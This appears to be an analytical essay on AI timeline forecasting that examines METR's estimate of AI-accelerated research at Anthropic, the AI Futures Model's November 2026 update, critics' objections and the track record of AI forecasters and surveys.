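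Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift turned out to matter most. Anthropic's staff had reported a coding uplift of about 4 in April, but he chose 2, partly because METR's trials had found much smaller gains and Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for research labour as a whole. The team calculated from staff surveys that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. Starting from 4, that trend would have reached about 11 by October, when Anthropic's polls averaged 12.

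The staff's answers followed a fairly steady trend, and someone who had extended it would have been less surprised in November. But the steady trend doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because it would be just as smooth if employees overestimated their speed-up by a similar factor each time.

### How METR's estimates become 1.7

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's report implied an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. The simplest route to that figure starts with METR's main estimate, that AECI scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and its guess that AI supplied about 80% of the increase:

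1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Dividing the increase in another way changes the answer little. For example, treating AI and the other causes as multiplying factors gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. The uncertainty in METR's estimate of the overall pace affects the answer much more.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. The chance was so low because, with his August inputs, a coding uplift of 2 in August grows to only about 2.5 by November. Even if that uplift applied to all research labour, algorithmic research would be 1.66 times as fast as usual under Greenblatt's formula. Algorithms supply only a half to two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, so overall progress would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Reaching 1.7 would take a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 5, even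 without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

The team also compared the result with *AI 2027*. At one point in the scenario, AI makes a company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, which by the same arithmetic makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), the team used its model to reconstruct the rest of the scenario's path and found that the scenario reaches a 1.7-fold speedup in about April 2027. METR's estimate is therefore five months ahead of the scenario.

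That comparison covers only one quantity. In August, the team had judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and AI's effect on software research was one of the measures furthest behind. That measure went from well behind schedule to five months ahead in one quarter, so it was probably never known very precisely.

### Keeping only the runs that match

The team did not have time to build a new model, so it filtered the old model's randomly drawn simulations, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date for SAR in those simulations was February 2027.

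This is a standard way to learn from an observation. Its advantage over changing parameters by hand is that modelers don't have to decide whether the surprise means that AI codes better than expected, has better research taste or depends less on compute. The surviving simulations include all of these explanations, in proportion to how plausible the original parameters made them.

The team then also required simulations to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May, which made the forecast dates later. If the part of the acceleration above 1 grows at a constant percentage rate, a rise from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November means it doubled every 3.3 months, and progress would reach four times its historical pace in June 2027. A rise from 0.1 in May would mean it doubled every 2.1 months, and progress would reach the same pace in late March of that year. In most simulations that passed the November test,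 the acceleration had grown faster than the May figure allows, so removing them made the median date later.

If adding one data point from only six months before the first changes a forecast, the forecast depends heavily on the recent growth rate, which is very uncertain here. If the true figures were 1.3 in May and 1.6 in November, the excess over 1 would be doubling every six months instead of every 3.3 months.

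Filtering also treats METR's estimate as certain. If METR's evidence is ten times as likely when the true acceleration is at least 1.7 as when it is lower, a forecaster who starts with the model's 4% probability of such an acceleration should raise it to only 29%. Someone who fully trusted the August model would still think METR's estimate was probably too high. The team evidently trusted METR more than its own model, which is reasonable because METR saw internal data and the model's estimate of current uplift was mostly guesswork. But it is then odd to rely on the same model for the date of SAR.

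An outcome is also evidence against a model that assigned it a very low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the model has the right structure, and a 20% chance to a rival model that assigned a 30% probability to an acceleration of 1.7. If the acceleration is real, her confidence in the original structure should fall from 80% to 35%. The filtered median of February 2027 applies only if that structure is right. Filtering changes only how likely each parameter value is, so it can't add a cause that the model left out.

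For example, if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the pace should level off once it has caught up. The AI Futures Model doesn't include one-time gains like this, so a simulation can reach 1.7 only if AI already contributes a great deal to research, and an AI that useful soon becomes an SAR. If the model is wrong about the cause of the acceleration, its forecast would be much too early, and none of the surviving simulations would reveal the mistake.

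In the median surviving simulation, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched that of a median researcher at the leading company. People can check this claim, but the evidence is mixed. Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR's researchers reportedly found no use for any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them, and OpenAI's staff were still complaining about their agents' judgement. If AI's taste is well below the median researcher's, most of the simulations behind the February date are wrong about the present, and their forecasts deserve little weight.

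Lifland and colleagues examined the model's parameters and structure to find out why it failed, but they called this analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. Until they know what went wrong, the filtered model is best read as an estimate of how soon SAR could arrive if the old structure is sound and METR is right.

### The simpler extrapolations

The team did not rely on the filtered model alone. It also extended several trends directly, and all of them gave later dates:

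| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model (November condition only) | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

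The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation, and estimates when its research taste will be good enough. The two dates depend on whether the calculation allows for parameter uncertainty. The filtered model gives an earlier date because it includes further automation and usually starts with better taste.

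The method based on ECI points assumes that each additional point multiplies AI's effect on research by more than the previous one did, because that effect grew too quickly over the past year for the multiplier to have been constant. The team extended the increase in a straight line. This puts SAR in December 2027 if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and in July if AI had no meaningful effect on research a year ago. SAR arrives sooner if AI was contributing less a year ago, because its contribution must then have grown faster.

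The latest date comes from the staff's own reports. The team says this date may be too late, because more automation should make uplift grow faster than exponentially, or too early, because employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Reported uplift roughly tripled between April and October. At that rate, employees would be working more than 450 times as fast by the middle of 2028, which is far beyond any speedup people can judge from experience.

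The range from July 2027 to mid-2028 shows how much of the November update remains without the filtered model. Extending the recent pace in a straight line is enough to bring SAR to 2027, so that conclusion doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. But these methods don't provide independent confirmation, because they all use recent data from Anthropic, and most of them would give later dates if METR had overestimated the acceleration.

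### Objections to the November forecast

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He also thinks much of the change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. He points out that with exponential growth, small errors in the growth rate make large differences to the predicted date.

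His complaint that people should have updated earlier fits the August forecast, in which Kokotajlo gave less weight to the staff surveys. It is less fair to people who had good reason to doubt company statements. METR's report was new evidence because an outside group had examined the data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the figure that the team used to filter its model. He attributes part of it to experiment compute. He calculates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

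Tadepalli also tests whether a large labour uplift is believable by asking what a company would give up to keep it. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. The figure for staff is so high because extra people get in each other's way. Research effort is usually assumed to rise with the square root of headcount, so making everyone seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times the staff. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

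OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would give up suggests a much smaller effect. Tadepalli converts the answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 1.10 to 1.12. An acceleration that small would have been consistent with the August model's forecast, and there would have been no reason to filter it. However, the survey compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with unaided work, and it covered a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift at Anthropic was higher. His trades are a good reason to doubt a figure of 7 or 12, but an acceleration of 1.7 might need an uplift of only 4 or 5, and less if experiment compute grew too.

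Google's recovery is further evidence for his view. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon have largely closed the gap. If research help from internal models were now the main source of progress, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. The recovery doesn't show that this help is small, because Google could have caught up through more compute or better decisions, and the gap between the companies' unreleased models may still be wide.

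Tadepalli's most important objection concerns the step from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work. The November update gives a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. In the AI Futures Model, an SAR reaches TED-AI by doing more AI research. People with longer timelines often expect other obstacles, such as the difficulty of collecting training data in fields outside AI research. METR studied only how AI affects AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about this step, and they could accept an SAR in 2027 while still expecting TED-AI to take many more years.

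### Earlier automation and an intelligence explosion

Davidson also separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's report. One is that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and the other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even with a fixed stock of compute. He thinks the report is strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for this continued acceleration.

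The case for earlier automation is that, if METR is right, AI already contributes more to research than Davidson expected and is also improving faster.

An explosion requires each improvement in AI to cause a larger one. Davidson divides this feedback loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

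The evidence most changed his view of how AI capability translates into research labour. During the year that METR studied, capabilities rose by about two years' worth of normal progress, while the research labour that AI supplied seems to have risen enormously. He had expected a capability gain of that size to add much less labour.

Davidson changed his mind much less about the link from labour to total effort. In a version of his analysis from 12 November, he wrote that Anthropic had doubled its pace through extra labour without running short of compute, and that this ruled out the strong bottleneck views of some economists. Six days later, he wrote only that the evidence counted against the most extreme of these views. The later wording is better, because METR had excluded faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. The evidence also can't test the view that Davidson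 finds most plausible, which is that compute will limit progress only once progress is several times faster than today. Research could also slow down if companies could not keep increasing the size of their training runs, because some algorithms may work only in larger models.

The link from research effort to capability now looks slightly stronger to Davidson. Some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier to make rather than from more research effort. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should update more on this link, since something must explain the faster progress. In the later version, Davidson added that this does not hold if hiring or experiment compute also sped up.

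Strengthening one link may not be enough. In an invented example, each of the three links has a number, which is the percentage gain that follows from a 1% gain in the quantity before it. If the three numbers multiply to more than 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

| | Capability to labour | Labour to effort | Effort to capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.79 |
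| After the report | 1.8 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 1.40 |
| After the report, if compute later runs short | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.86 |

With the report's numbers, the loop accelerates instead of fading out, but a later shortage of compute would make it fade again. Anthropic's compute grew throughout the period METR studied, so nobody has yet observed how the loop behaves when compute stays fixed.

Davidson now thinks an explosion is more likely than he had thought, but he is still unsure whether one will happen and is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project seems to be. In its November post, the team also lists a simple model of his that predicts superintelligence in about a year, and infers from it that SAR would arrive in 2027. That prediction applies only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which Davidson considers uncertain. Even without an explosion, he expects full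 automation of AI research to speed up progress greatly, and in the earlier version of his analysis he put the increase at two to three times.

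## Forecasting records and what outsiders can check

Nobody can score a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 until that year is over, and a forecast of 2050 may take decades to score. For now, the best test of accuracy is how well forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue. Most of them underestimated AI progress, and extending the recent trend would often have been more accurate than their judgement. Outsiders can check much of this record, but not the company data behind the strongest evidence of 2026.

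### Scoring forecasts before the milestone arrives

In January 2026, Cotra gave AI a 10% chance of fully automating AI research by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance will have been only slightly more accurate, having given the actual outcome a 99% chance compared with Cotra's 90%. A reader who had trusted the two forecasters equally should then favour the more sceptical one by 52% to 48%.

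A whole argument is also hard to grade while some of its predictions are unresolved. *Situational Awareness*, an essay from 2024, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as still open or too early to grade.

Forecasters therefore need questions that resolve sooner. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) describes one approach, which is to ask several overlapping questions about a vague concept and combine the answers into an index. This takes more work, and some concepts are still hard to capture.

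Scoring the answers fairly requires a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, where lower is better:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 0% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.30, and if she says 50% to be cautious, it rises to 0.25.

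A simple count of hits doesn't reward forecasters for honesty. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties, but without probabilities, readers can't tell which these predictions were.

### A trend, a scenario and a model

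Cotra's January forecast for METR's 50% time horizon has nearly resolved. She expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 by the end of 2026. Her forecast was a little higher because recent growth might have been faster than that trend.

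By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but the model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, for November, which is at the top of her January range. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will end the year a little above 50 hours, about twice her January forecast and half her March one. The comparison with March is rough because that forecast was about METR's old kind of task, and METR has since added more open-ended ones.

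She would have done better in January if she had trusted the recent trend. METR published a doubling time of 4.3 months that month, and at that rate five hours becomes about 35 hours in a year.

The size of her error depends on the scale. By November, the horizon had risen 1.8 times as far as she expected for the whole year measured in hours, but only 1.3 times as far measured in doublings. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, so any claim that progress was some multiple of the expected pace depends on the choice of measure.

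*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress in its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 of its quantitative predictions with what happened in 2025 and put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

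The result depends a good deal on how they weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so they averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also found that AI's contribution to research lagged behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was contributing in early 2025. Progress on time horizons almost exactly matched a typical fast run of their model, but was only 66% as fast as their published curve, which contained an error.

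The same group's forecasts have now been both too fast and too slow. Its timelines grew longer over 2025, and its August 2026 model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied. Bio Anchors had also been too slow, because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. These models have produced few other results that anyone can score, so there is too little evidence to say whether they are more accurate than unaided judgement.

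### Surveys, panels and forecasting platforms

Surveys have a longer record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives results for 421 people who answered a survey by the group AI Digest:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
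| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were unusually bullish, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast benchmarks well but still predicted only half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Even with the correct figure, $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many of them assumed would have given at most $19 billion.

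People with a wider range of views did worse on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other, mostly geopolitical, questions. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

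FRI now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

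The experts' answer matches the old trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from the survey's figure of 1.5 hours, that rate gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, while doubling every 4.3 months gives 5.8 hours. The true figure in November was probably between four and seven hours, if the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons holds. The experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability. On the November trend, AI should reach that horizon by spring 2027.

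The largest misses were in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Even in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance for that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Todd dates AI's solution of one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, to September 2026. The AI-assisted proof of another,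 the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress don't seem to have lacked general forecasting skill. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly tests AI systems against its best human forecasters on questions about world events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because both kinds of forecaster do well on most subjects but keep underestimating AI.

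### Which way the errors lean

Since 2022, most forecasts of AI's abilities have been too slow. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey, in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded that overall they had got the pace about right.

The direction of forecasters' errors also depends on what they were forecasting. A researcher writing in a personal capacity on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. His own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 looks too high. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests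 that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

The misses are also correlated. The Olympiad medal, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all involve mathematics, and the misses all stem from the same advance, reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. Someone who failed to foresee that advance would get all three questions wrong. The record is therefore strong evidence that forecasters underestimated reasoning models, but weaker evidence that they will underestimate future advances.

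Simple trend extrapolation has a good record against human judgement. In FRI's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat either extending the current trend or assuming no change. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. However, these scores cover all 38 resolved questions, including some on nuclear weapons and energy, where little changed. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts of AI benchmarks.

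A forecaster also has to choose which trend to extend. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. The new rate turned out to be better for forecasting time horizons, but the newest rate was very bad for forecasting revenue, because Anthropic's growth in early 2026 fell sharply within a quarter. A reasonable rule is to prefer the recent trend when there is at least a year of data behind it, and to widen the forecast interval when there are only a few months.

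Accuracy about next year's benchmarks is also weak evidence of accuracy about the milestones. In FRI's tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. Forecasters can agree on every benchmark and still disagree about how useful a high-scoring system would be for real research.

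### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can see the assumptions in a published model, but *AI Futures Model Dec 2025 Update* (2026) notes that many of the AI Futures Model's settings are judgement calls. An outsider can replace Kokotajlo's coding uplift of 2 with the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported and see how the forecast date changes, but can't use the model to determine which value is right.

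Outsiders can also check a public benchmark by repeating the measurement or reanalysing the results. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare their own time horizons with METR's. ErnestScribbler published the code for his reanalysis, but still needed unpublished data from METR to test one possible bias. If METR released everything, outsiders could run that test, but companies could also train on the tasks. Public benchmarks also stop being useful once the best models approach the maximum score.

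The strongest signals of 2026 came from inside AI companies. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders who accept the estimate of doubled progress are mostly trusting METR to be competent and independent.

Companies can have reasons both to overstate and to understate their AI progress. A company that is selling shares benefits if investors believe its AI is improving quickly. The same company may want to report slower progress if crossing a threshold in its safety policy would bring new obligations. It also has a commercial reason to hide methods that rivals could copy. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that every company exaggerates.

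Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing evidence of hacking ability. A company can also change its own definitions. AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers.

AI developers also try to raise their scores on particular benchmarks. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some developers have staff whose job is to raise the score. A rise on such a test is weaker evidence of ability elsewhere than a rise on a test nobody is optimising for. But companies can't raise a score at will. Both *AI 2027* and AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, in some cases because the forecasters expected companies to concentrate on it.

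Finally, measurements arrive late. The RE-Bench result for 2025 comes from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had reported scores for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which may have done better, and it covers only five of the seven problems. Todd dates the three-hour horizon to April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, but METR's figure appeared on 8 May. At the November rate, a month's delay misses growth of about 21%. The delay is longer for models that a company uses internally before release.

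Productivity is becoming slower to measure as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much the agents help.

### Signals and models compared

How quickly a forecast responds to new data depends on how often someone updates it as well as on how quickly the data arrive. AI Futures Project planned quarterly revisions and published its November forecast five days after METR's report. LEAP waited nine months to repeat its question about AI's impact by 2040, which experts answer on a ten-level scale. Their average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 while coding agents became widely useful. This small revision could still be correct, since the question is about society in 2040 rather than the next model.

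| Signal or model | Accuracy | Transparency | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Good for the recent trend, poor for the best models because few tasks are hard enough | Fairly high, because outsiders have reanalysed the results, though some data remain private | Fairly quick for a new model, slow when METR has to build harder tasks |
| Capability demonstrations | Poor for dates, because one success doesn't give a success rate | High for results such as proofs, low for failed attempts that companies don't publish | Immediate, because the result is public on the day |
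| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fair, because it caught the 2024 speed-up but other measures put it at half the size | High, because Epoch AI publishes the scores and the method | Fairly quick, because a new model needs results on only some benchmarks |
| Perplexity | Fair within one company, but it misses gains from reinforcement learning | Low, because companies choose the test text and seldom publish scores | Quick inside a company, slow for everyone else |
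| Company data on research speed | Uncertain, because METR's plausible range for Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3 | Low, because companies withhold the most useful evidence | Potentially the quickest, because it covers unreleased models, but METR's review took 11 weeks |
| Revenue | Good for demand, poor for capability, because prices and chip shortages also affect it | High for Anthropic's audited accounts, lower for leaked figures | Quarterly at best for audited figures |
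| Output growth and interest rates | Poor for research milestones, because many other causes affect both | High, because the data are public | Slow for growth, quick for interest rates |
| Compute-based models | Too slow at first, because they underestimated algorithmic progress | High, because readers can replace any input | Slow, because new capabilities don't change the compute requirement unless someone revises it |
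| AI Futures Model | Mixed, because its authors' scenario was too fast for 2025 and its August forecast too slow | High for the equations, lower for inputs that rest on private judgement | Quick, because the team revises it often, though in November it had to filter the old version |
| Kwa's simpler model | Untested, because its main output has not resolved | Very high, because a reader can check it with a calculator | Limited, because it needs the share of research that AI can do, which nobody measures well |
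| Expert panels and platforms | Too slow on recent AI progress, though medians beat individuals | High for the forecasts, lower for the reasoning behind them | Slow, because panels may not repeat a question for months |
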